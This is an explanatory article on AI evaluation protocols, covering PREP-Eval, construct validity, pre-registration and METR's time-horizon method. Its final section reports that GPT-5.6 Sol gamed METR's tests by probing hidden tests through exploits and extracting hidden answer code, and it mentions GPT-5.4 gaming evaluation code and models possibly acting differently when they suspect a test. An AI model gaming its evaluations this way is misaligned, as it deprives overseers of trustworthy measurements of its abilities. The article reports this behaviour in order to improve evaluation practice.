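# Structured protocols for AI evaluations and their value as assurance

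## What an evaluation protocol is and what it is supposed to guarantee

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how much harm it could help someone cause. Companies publish evaluation results when they release a model, and governments, buyers and journalists use those results to decide how far to trust it. An evaluation protocol is a written sequence of steps that evaluators follow to plan and run such a test, analyse the output and report the result. Researchers, testing organisations and governments have published several since 2024. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

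### The decisions behind one score

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published twelve scores for the same model on the same set of games. The lowest, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, was 17.5%.

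The score depended on reasoning effort and the harness. Reasoning effort is roughly how much work the model does on a problem before it acts. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the "provider adapter" harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. The best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, while every setting in the adapter scored at least 96.7%.

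ARC Prize labels both conditions, so readers can find all this out, but many did not. The comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The outlet admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

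Most of the decisions behind a published score are hard to recover. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) examined recent system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model. They found very little on why the developer had chosen its benchmarks, whether it had run others and left them out, why it had tested some behaviours and not others, or whether the test questions overlapped with the training data. When developers gave a reason for choosing a benchmark, it was mostly the benchmark's popularity.

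Grading a multiple-choice test requires only an answer key, but grading a long written answer requires a judge, which is often another language model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may favour answers from models in its own family, and that the order in which a judge sees two answers can affect the verdict. A reader who sees only a percentage doesn't know who the judge was or what instructions it had.

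An evaluator who leaves out runs can considerably inflate a reported score, even if every run is valid. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, whatever the prompt. A single run will usually score within about five points of 50%. If the evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports only the best result, the reported score will average about 59%, even though none of the prompts helped.

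### Protocols, benchmarks, checklists and reporting standards

A benchmark is a test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, their worked example, the task is to solve grade-school maths word problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Two teams can get different scores on GSM8K by using different prompts and numbers of attempts. A protocol governs those choices, along with the earlier choice of GSM8K over some other test.

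Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the operating procedures of a test: which questions to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score the output. PREP-Eval covers more, with six phases that start with the purpose of the evaluation and end with a registered report. The wider sense is more useful for deciding whether to believe a result, because an evaluator can mislead people without tampering with the run, by choosing which tests to report.

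A checklist sets out items to do or disclose, and the evaluator marks each as met or not met. Bean and colleagues offer one for people who build benchmarks, with items such as reporting the uncertainty of every primary score. They recommend publishing it as an appendix and explaining each skipped item. A reporting standard specifies what a published evaluation must disclose, and it applies once the work is over. *Eval Factsheets* and the scheme in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) are both reporting standards.

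Carro and colleagues argue that filling in a factsheet after an evaluation can make questionable practices look legitimate and give "a false sense of quality". The worry seems right, because a developer that ran nine benchmarks and published only the best three can truthfully complete a factsheet about those three.

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. PREP-Eval has checklists inside its phases and doubles as a reporting template. It also acknowledges that the order of its steps is an idealisation, and that evaluators will often have to go back and change things. A protocol of this kind differs from a long checklist mainly because evaluators write part of it before they know the test results.

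### What the test has to get right

A construct is the property an evaluation is meant to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. A test is needed because nobody can observe the construct directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces this idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl.

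Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths. But solving the problems also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models score markedly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Anyone who cites a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning in general is using the test to measure a different construct.

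This weakness is common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers had a single reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that had two, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. The review also stops at 2024 and may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

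Later work gives no sign that the problem has been solved. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, few if any have had their construct validity checked. Without that check on an old reasoning test, comparing a new one with it proves little. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) left comparison with an established measure out of its framework because no such measure existed for the properties it examined.

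External validity is the degree to which a result from test conditions holds in real use. A model that answers one-line questions about refunds well may do badly with a customer who writes four angry paragraphs and changes the subject halfway. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises making prompts, style of interaction and difficulty resemble the intended use as far as is practical. ARC Prize acknowledges that its own games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can check whether the model mentions such a suspicion, but the Network notes that a model may suspect a test without saying so.

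Reproducibility means that another team, following the same written steps, gets the same result. A team that tried to reproduce Astra's 99.9% with the standard harness would fail, and wouldn't understand why unless it knew about the adapter. Carro and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating the published results. Even with scripts, results can differ, because two companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities, and a model's answers vary somewhat between runs even at the least random setting. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also notes that a benchmark can yield the same score every time while systematically missing part of what it is meant to measure.

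Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must show that their model evaluations have external validity, reproducibility and internal validity. Internal validity means roughly that the score reflects the model's performance on the task and was not produced by a bug or leaked answer.

The Code also covers elicitation, which is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Evaluators who do too little of it miss abilities that a determined user would find. The Code therefore requires at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Too much tuning on the test questions themselves inflates the score, as in the example of the twenty prompts. The usual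 remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and test on another. The British government's AI Security Institute adopted this split, but acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that it was a long way from the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach. A protocol can make evaluators separate the two sets and log every attempt, but it is much less help in deciding when they have tried hard enough.

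### Why one field was not enough

Running a static benchmark takes a set of questions, an answer key and a script. Carro and colleagues describe a shift from this format towards experiments that use methods from several disciplines, bigger teams and longer timetables. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) draws its list of good practices from machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology. The protocols rely mainly on four practices borrowed from other fields.

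PREP-Eval takes its staged structure from the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), which a large consortium wrote in the late 1990s. CRISP-DM divides a project into phases, each with its own tasks and documented outputs. It fits evaluation imperfectly, because data miners usually start with existing data, whereas evaluators have to produce theirs by experiment, and CRISP-DM gives little guidance on designing experiments. Even so, new staged methods continue to appear, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, which has four stages.

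AI evaluation took the habit of looking for failure from software testing and computer security. A software tester normally has a specification that defines a pass, but no one has written one for what a general-purpose language model knows, and many of its tasks, such as drawing a picture, have no single right answer. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points, comes from computer security. Carro and colleagues want red teamers to estimate risk from how likely each problem is and how much damage it would do, rather than just collect as many problems as possible, as a traditional team might.

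Psychology and the other social sciences contributed ideas about measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument, and the measurements it produces. For fairness, the explicit definition might be that a model gives the same advice to two loan applicants who differ only in name. The instrument would then be a set of paired applications, and the measurements would be the differences in the replies. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the word "fairness" to a dataset. Carro and colleagues mention four well-known fairness benchmarks that show the consequences. All four had severe weaknesses in defining what they measured.

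Clinical trials are the model for writing the plan in advance. Drug developers have an incentive to bury failed results and side effects, so most jurisdictions make them register their methods and analysis plans, and get approval, before the trial. Researchers in psychology and other sciences adopted a version called pre-registration, in which they deposit a time-stamped plan before the results are known. They may still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did. AI companies have much the same incentive to make their products look good, which is the argument for borrowing the remedy. (How well the remedy works is a separate, empirical matter.)

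The AI Security Institute also had a practical motive. It often has little time between getting access to a model and the model's release, so its staff write and approve the methods, the elicitation guidelines and even the expected form of the headline claims beforehand. They leave the final prompts out of the plan because nobody can choose them before trying the model.

### Better, more legible, or something to rely on

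People who recommend protocols tend to promise several benefits at once, but each needs its own evidence. A protocol might improve the evaluation by leading the team to define what it is measuring and catch bugs. It might let readers see what the team did and why. Or it might give outsiders who cannot repeat the work a reason to rely on the result.

PREP-Eval allows evaluation plans to be registered privately. A private plan can improve a test considerably, but outside readers learn nothing from it. Documenting a badly chosen benchmark in exhaustive detail doesn't make the evaluation any better, but it lets readers see what is wrong with it.

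Reliance is the hardest to get. Carro and colleagues expect that pre-registration will improve trust and that third parties will believe developers' claims. Perhaps they will, but developers would welcome that belief whether or not it was justified. Even with impeccable documents, an outsider has only the evaluator's word that the log is complete and that nobody ran the test before registering the plan. Carro and colleagues call this last practice covert "post-registration". They answer that reviewers who see a public plan may require changes to it, which are hard to make once the study has finished. This is a sensible answer, but it depends on reviewers having the standing to demand changes, because otherwise the time stamp proves only when the file arrived.

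The outsider wants assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim. Auditors use the word more strictly to mean an independent practitioner's conclusion about a claim, judged against stated criteria, and they distinguish levels of assurance. AI evaluation initially provided little assurance in either sense. In 2024, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too new for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Two years later, *EvalSafetyGap* still cautions against using benchmark results alone as assurance for policy decisions.

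## PREP-Eval: six phases from stated goals to a registered report

PREP-Eval has ten authors, from universities, the Alan Turing Institute in London, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the European Commission's AI Office. The two from the AI Office wrote in a personal capacity. The protocol is meant to work for any evaluation of any kind of AI, but especially for small and medium-sized teams that are adapting somebody else's model to a new use and have no testing routine of their own. It came after a 2025 framework in which Carro and colleagues described the elements of an evaluation without prescribing an order of work. Carro, Burnell and colleagues list the manuscript, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, as still under review.

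The six phases contain 18 tasks, and an appendix breaks them into 38 short task lists. Twenty-four of the 38 belong to the first three phases, which come before the team collects any data.

### What it borrowed

Carro and colleagues took the phases, documented outputs and task lists from CRISP-DM, the data-mining standard. Phase 1 repeats several steps from CRISP-DM's Business Understanding phase, in which a team works out what its client wants before working with the data. They also kept CRISP-DM's loop, so a team can use what it learned about the system in one full pass to set new goals for another.

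They think CRISP-DM has outlasted more complex rivals because it is simple and pragmatic. But it offers little help with experiments, so PREP-Eval needed its own instructions on choosing tests, running pilots and collecting a model's output.

The software testing life cycle starts with analysis and planning, then runs in a nearly straight line. PREP-Eval follows the same order but leaves more room to return to earlier phases. Carro and colleagues point out that software testers have no single agreed version of their cycle. Because AI evaluators often have no specification to test against, PREP-Eval produces an estimate rather than the pass or fail of a software test.

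They identify no comparable mismatch for pre-registration, since evaluations share many parts with scientific experiments. Their contribution was to build it into the workflow. The team files a plan at the end of phase 3 and a report at the end of phase 6. They call these two filings the desirable minimum and suggest that teams working in short cycles also keep a version history. They leave open who would receive and manage the registrations, and what to do about trade secrets or information too dangerous to publish. These are large gaps, because registration can't hold teams to their plans unless someone runs the registry.

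### Goals, objectives and estimators

Carro and colleagues separate an evaluation's project goal, which is the question or decision that prompted the work, from its technical objectives, which are the quantities the team will measure to address that goal. In their one hypothetical case, police search recordings from airports and train stations for a suspect's face, and may replace the software they use. The goal is to find out whether system B is better than system A for that job. The objectives are five measures of accuracy, broken down by race, gender and age.

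Many evaluations start with a measure and never state their purpose. Overall accuracy alone, for instance, would be a poor measure of software that police use to find a suspect in snapshots. If the suspect appears in one snapshot out of every thousand, software that never finds anybody is right 99.9% of the time. A team that has written "find suspects" at the top of its plan is more likely to notice this problem.

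The success criteria in PREP-Eval apply to the evaluation, not to the system being evaluated. The police study succeeds if it shows decision-makers where system B is better, worse or no different, with errors below 1%, even if system B turns out to be useless.

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from a sample. Carro and colleagues use the word more broadly for the main result of any evaluation, such as a benchmark score, an estimate of risk in a particular setting, or a model of the system's abilities that predicts how it will do on new tasks. A team that calls its result an estimate has to say what it is estimating and how large the error is. Carro and colleagues advise red teamers to estimate risk for the same reason.

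The worked cases apply the idea less carefully. Each has an entry for "metric estimators", but in three of the six it gives only a number of repetitions, such as five runs per scenario or three random seeds. A newcomer who copied those entries would not learn what an estimator is.

### Phases 1 to 3: up to the registered plan

The phases below share one example, and all its results are invented. An online shop wants to know whether an AI agent can settle refund enquiries without a person checking each one.

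**Phase 1** produces a statement of purpose, a set of technical objectives and an assessment of the team's situation. In the statement of purpose (task 1.1), the team describes who has a stake in the result, where the system will operate, what the key terms mean and what question it wants to answer. The shop's managers have said they will let the agent work alone only if its success rate is clearly above 80%. The team defines success as the outcome the shop's refund policy prescribes.

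For the objectives (1.2), the team names the exact version of the agent and the quantity it will estimate, which is the share of refund enquiries that the agent resolves successfully. The team wants to estimate this share to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, meaning that if it repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true share.

The situation assessment (1.3) has eleven task lists, more than any other task. The team secures access to the agent, takes stock of its staff, money, hardware and data, separates fixed constraints from negotiable ones, and asks whether its expectations might bias the design. It also writes a contingency plan for each risk. Carro and colleagues mention typical risks to the project, such as delays or poor data, but not damage that the test itself might do.

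In **Phase 2**, the team chooses a method, justifies the choice and specifies the analysis. It surveys the available tests and notes their strengths and limitations (2.1), then picks one or designs its own (2.2). Carro and colleagues warn against choosing a test just because it is popular. The shop's team rejects a public customer-service benchmark because hardly any of the questions are about refunds. It decides instead to draw enquiries at random from last year's records and have two employees grade each of the agent's answers.

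The team also has to decide how it will analyse the answers (2.3), and for that it needs to know how many enquiries to use. The task lists call for a large enough dataset but contain no formula. The usual one for a proportion starts from the margin of error, which at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of cases. Setting the margin to 0.03 and solving for n gives:

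n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.03²

If the true rate is 90%, the team needs about 384 cases. A rate of 50% requires the most, about 1,067, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so three runs of the same enquiry don't count as three cases, and three messages from one customer may not either.

The number of cases the shop's team needs depends on the rate it is trying to find out. The agent did well in the vendor's demonstrations, so the team expects about 90% and budgets for 400 enquiries.

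**Phase 3** produces a project plan (3.1) and a pre-registration (3.2). The plan sets out stages, dates, resources and deliverables, and the whole team comments on a draft before finalizing it. The team then combines the plan with its documents from phases 1 and 2, removes names, exact dates and anything sensitive, and deposits the result in a repository that timestamps it. The team may publish the registration, keep it private or show it only to a review board. The shop's team registers the agent's version, the 400 enquiries, the definition of success, the two graders, the analysis, and a rule that any handover to a human counts as a failure.

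Real registrations can be much more detailed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concerns researchers who try different model settings until one gives the answer they want. Its registration fixed the datasets, 11 configurations, the text-generation settings, the rules for reading and excluding answers, and the thresholds for calling something hacking. It also committed the study to testing models that the providers had not yet released. Nobody could have run that part of the study before registering it, a form of cheating that an ordinary time stamp cannot rule out.

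### Phases 4 to 6: from the pilot to the report

**Phase 4** produces a clean set of results. The team sets up the experiment and may run a pilot (4.1), collects the full data (4.2), and cleans and checks them (4.3), which includes measuring how often the graders agreed. The pilot comes after registration, so a useful pilot will often require changes to the registered plan.

The shop's team tries 50 enquiries and the agent succeeds in 36 of them, or 72%. If the true rate were 72%, the team would need about 860 cases for a 3-point margin. But with a pilot of only 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. The team therefore raises the sample to 1,067, which is enough for a 3-point margin at any true rate.

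The graders have also found a fault in the handover rule. The shop's policy requires the agent to pass suspected fraud to a human, but the agent has been losing marks for doing so. The team decides to count a handover as a success where the policy requires one. It keeps the 50 pilot enquiries out of the final sample because it has already used them to adjust the rules.

Changing a plan after a pilot is much safer than changing it once the real results are coming in. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a test of an autonomous research agent, the researchers ran a pilot and then registered a plan for five counted runs that excluded it. After three of the five had finished and they had seen the results, they amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run. They disclosed this, so a reader can discount the pilot. Without the registration, a reader would have had to trust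 their account of the original plan.

**Phase 5** produces the estimates and their margins of error. The team explores the data (5.1), carries out the planned analysis (5.2), and then tests its assumptions and investigates odd results (5.3). This order is questionable because the team may revise the analysis plan and set rules for excluding cases during the exploration, when it has just seen how the system did. Carro and colleagues require a documented reason for such changes, but a team could easily find a plausible reason to drop cases where the system did badly. Running the registered analysis first and exploring afterwards would be safer.

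The shop's agent succeeds in 907 of the 1,067 enquiries (85.0% ± 2.1 points). Under the registered rule on handovers, it would have succeeded in 864 (81.0% ± 2.4 points).

**Phase 6** produces the conclusions (6.1), a review of what worked and what didn't in the evaluation (6.2), a decision on next steps (6.3) and the final report (6.4). The team files the report alongside the original registration and explains every deviation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a registered audit of academic AI evaluations, gives its deviations a section of their own. Carro and colleagues prescribe no format for them. The shop's team might use a table:

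| Item | Registered plan | What the team did | Reason | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 400 enquiries | 1,067 enquiries | The pilot gave 72%, against an expected 90% | A margin of 2.1 points, where 400 enquiries would have given 3.5 |
| Handovers to a human | Always a failure | A success where the policy requires one | The registered rule penalised correct behaviour | 85.0%, where the registered rule would have given 81.0% |

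The team would add that it made both changes after the pilot and before the main run. The larger sample only makes the estimate more precise, but the change to the handover rule affects the conclusion. Under the new rule, the range is 82.9% to 87.1%, entirely above the managers' 80%. Under the registered rule, it is 78.6% to 83.4%, which includes 80%. The new rule is probably better, but a manager who saw only "85.0%" wouldn't know how much the result depended on the choice of rule.

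### Six trial applications

Carro and colleagues tried the protocol on five published studies and the hypothetical police case. They took three studies through all six phases: Casper and colleagues' attack on GPT-3, Binkyte's study of fairness between AI agents, and Didolkar and colleagues' study of mathematical reasoning. They stopped at phase 3 with the police case and the other two studies, which covered an automated red-teaming method and CHOPS, a real customer-service agent unrelated to the refund example.

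None of the five teams had publicly registered a plan, and all five published before PREP-Eval existed. Carro and colleagues therefore reconstructed the plans from the finished papers and estimated the timetables. They warn that they may have misinterpreted some details.

Hindsight also influenced these exercises. The success criteria for CHOPS, which belong in phase 1, begin "The project is considered successful for two main reasons". In the GPT-3 case, the plan refers to raising the rate of false statements from a standard 30%, and phase 5 presents the same 30% as a finding. The exercises show that PREP-Eval's headings can fit a variety of studies, but not what happens when a team has to fill them in before it knows the results.

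The full applications are more informative, because Carro and colleagues read those papers as an auditor would and noted what was missing. Casper and colleagues had trained a program to write prompts that lead GPT-3 to state obvious falsehoods. With 100 of the program's prompts, 74% of the completions were false, compared with 30% for 100 ordinary prompts. Carro and colleagues found no margin of error, no breakdown by topic and no measure of how varied the prompts were, though variety was one of the aims. The program had mostly learned to write about American politicians and Russia.

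Carro and colleagues nevertheless record the target of more than 70% as met. By the formula used for the refund example, a rate of 74% in 100 cases has a margin of nearly 9 points, so the true rate could easily be below 70%. They had noticed the margin was missing but didn't apply one to the target.

In Binkyte's study, one GPT-4 agent proposed how to divide some tokens and another judged whether the offer was fair, in 24 scenarios run five times each. The audit found no threshold for statistical significance, no required accuracy for the simple models Binkyte trained to predict which offers the second agent would accept, and no account of how she prepared or explored the data. The reconstructed success criteria are weak too. One is that the study provides insights into how different kinds of fairness interact, and it's hard to imagine a result that would fail it.

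Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 sort maths problems by the skill they required, then gave models worked examples of the relevant skill. GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark was 94.3% with this method and 93.0% with ordinary step-by-step examples. The paper reports no margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether the gain is more than chance. The audit also found no check on whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, no explanation for using different randomness settings in different experiments, and no discussion of the evaluation's limitations.

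Completing the task lists honestly beforehand would probably have exposed most of these faults, though a competent peer reviewer might have found them too. No trial has compared evaluations done with and without PREP-Eval, so its benefit over ordinary care is unknown. The six cases can't replace a trial, because Carro and colleagues used cases like these to refine the protocol, and it would probably do better on them than on new ones.

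The police case is the only plan written without a finished study to copy from. It calls for 1,000 hours of video at one snapshot per second, but gives the total as 360,000 snapshots instead of 3.6 million. It also requires errors below 1% for every subgroup of race, gender and age, with only ten faces in each of 150 subgroups. If a system finds 90% of the faces it should, measuring that rate to within one point at 95% confidence takes about 3,460 independent cases, and thousands of pictures of the same ten people are not independent. Despite these problems, the plan has an entry for every task in phases 1 to 3. It also includes two weeks for outside experts to comment, and one of them might have caught the arithmetic error.

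### Whether it was the first, and who uses it

Carro and colleagues describe PREP-Eval as, to their knowledge, the first comprehensive step-by-step protocol for AI evaluation. Their conclusion makes the broader claim that it is "the first protocol for conducting evaluations of AI systems", which is wrong because METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, published an evaluation protocol in 2024. NIST released draft practices for benchmark evaluations in January 2026, at about the same time as PREP-Eval appeared. Neither document is in the paper's reference list.

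Carro and colleagues acknowledge that registering plans for machine-learning studies is also an older idea. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* sets out a two-part protocol, starting with questions that researchers answer before they train a model. The third and most defensible version of the claim, that PREP-Eval is the first attempt at a standard process for AI evaluation with pre-registration built in, seems about right. PREP-Eval's general order of work is now fairly common. The International Network's guide, published in July (NAAIMES, 2026), also starts with objectives, then selects the tests, and then designs the procedure for running them.

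By October 2026, no evaluation by an outside team following PREP-Eval, revised version of the protocol, or published critique had turned up. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the protocol is new and teams may keep their registrations private. *Evaluation Cards* cites PREP-Eval, but the two share an author, Anka Reuel, so the citation is little evidence of wider interest. The two would work well together, since the cards cover what evaluators publish and leave pilots and advance commitments to registration systems.

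Another mention comes from *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding application for a tool that would make such commitments checkable. According to the applicant, who has an obvious interest in showing a need for the tool, the pre-registration field in *Evaluation Cards* was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### Where it fits badly

Carro and colleagues advise against PREP-Eval when time is very short, when the work is purely exploratory, and when an established routine settles the methods and measures. The AI Security Institute has only brief access to models, so it writes its plans beforehand. But a team that receives a model on Monday and must report by Friday won't work through 24 task lists first unless it can reuse an old plan.

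The protocol also takes more work than filling in a form at the end. Carro and colleagues expect reusable materials and fewer badly planned experiments to offset some of that work, though they give no figures. They consider the effort most worthwhile when the results will be used as evidence, for instance in an audit or a high-stakes decision. Even then, the protocol doesn't require an independent review of the finished report.

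Human uplift studies are another poor fit. They measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. These studies examine the people as much as the system, and Carro and colleagues suggest that they may need protocols closer to those of psychology and the social sciences. They also doubt that a protocol accessible to small teams can cover everything a large laboratory does to evaluate a frontier model.

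Two omissions matter more for anyone deciding whether to rely on a result. Task 2.2 tells a team to design a new test if no existing one is suitable, but Carro and colleagues don't prescribe how, because the answer depends on what the team is testing and the techniques keep changing. That is reasonable, but a team could complete all six phases with a badly designed test that measures the wrong construct.

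They also leave out the decision to deploy. They note that an error rate of 1% may be fine for software that sorts pictures but catastrophic for a self-driving car. In the refund example, the shop's managers set the 80% threshold, and following the protocol would not tell them whether it is acceptable for a fifth of customers to get the wrong refund.

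## METR's protocol for testing AI agents and a result it could not settle

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, published its Example Protocol in March 2024, nearly two years before PREP-Eval. The protocol covers only the danger that an AI agent could do serious harm on its own. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center and announced its independence in September 2023, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding. AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports.

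### The Example Protocol of 2024

METR (2024) wanted a small team to be able to complete version 0.1 of its protocol in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars. It also wanted to fix the steps in advance, let outsiders check them, and rely as little as possible on the judgement of a few people.

The evaluator started with tasks that METR had sorted into seven levels by how long they take a person. Tasks at level 0 take one to four minutes, and each level up takes four times as long as the one below. A level 2 task might be to repair a faulty server. A level 4 task takes roughly a day and might be to replicate a machine-learning paper. At level 6, the agent had to find a weakness in a network and write a worm to exploit it. The top two levels had only one or two tasks, so they provided little evidence about how agents perform on the longest tasks.

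The next step was elicitation, in which the team improved the agent's prompts, tools and training on a development set. The team then tested the agent on separate tasks that METR had kept private. To judge whether the team had done enough elicitation, METR asked whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the score on the test tasks. This standard is sensible but hard to check, because the other team is usually hypothetical. METR cared more about this step than about keeping the tasks secret, because a developer that wanted a low score could skimp on elicitation without seeing the tasks.

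For the main run, the agent got a computing budget worth at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. METR had found that an agent's performance on the same task could vary widely between runs, so the evaluator had to track a 95% confidence interval. If the interval included a safety threshold, the evaluator either ran all the tasks again or treated the model as over the threshold. Repeated runs required a statistical correction, because an evaluator who repeats the tests until the result is favourable will often get that result by chance.

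Someone then read the transcript of every run that scored below full marks to check whether a fault in the test had caused the failure. A broken tool or an ambiguous instruction can make the model look weaker than it is. But this review would have missed an agent that stole the answer, because that run would have received full marks. METR also warned about memorised answers and told evaluators to check that success rates fell as tasks got harder, which might have exposed some cheating.

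To score the model, the evaluator averaged its success rate at each level and added the averages to get a total, L. A formula turned L into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's examples has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the last two. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

Finally, the evaluator adjusted the score for abilities that the test had failed to draw out or that further training might add, and compared the result with the thresholds for action. METR didn't supply these thresholds because it had none it felt it could defend. It offered only a cautious floor of one hour, below which a model seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. It also expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether a threshold was in the right place, which extra runs don't reduce.

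### What METR changed

METR doesn't appear to have issued a second version of the Example Protocol. It revised its practice through papers, new sets of tasks and a public tracker. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model has an estimated even chance of success. The human time indicates how difficult the task is, and the model usually finishes much faster.

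METR now calculates this number by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, so the new horizons aren't strictly comparable with those from the 2024 formula. Still, leading models now exceed the one-hour floor. In November 2025, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it a low-risk improvement on earlier models.

The current procedure keeps the split between development and test tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent makes six attempts at each test task, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff then look for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets the score without doing the work as intended. Several people check the flagged runs and settle the final scores, so the review covers undeserved successes as well as undeserved failures.

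METR (2026) also changed the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, which it released in January. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR altered or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. Even so, its February progress report described the larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models (METR, 2026). Since May, the tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

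### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR ran the 1.1 suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

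METR's standard rule is to mark cheating attempts as failures. It also worked out what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

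METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates are so far apart because much of the cheating occurred on tasks for which METR had the least data. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had nothing left for several informative long tasks. Whether Sol passed or failed those tasks therefore depended entirely on the scoring rule, and those results strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%. The 2024 formula gives a rough sense of the effect, since raising a model's success rate from zero to 100% at one level multiplies its horizon by four, and at two levels by 16.

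The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects the limited number of tasks and runs but not this problem, because its calculation assumes that the scoring rule is right. Both of the other estimates lie outside the interval.

Other choices in the analysis matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for error in the human completion times. A large systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The treatment of cheating may have had a similarly modest effect on the measured horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits allowed, but the article is AI-generated and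 is weak evidence.

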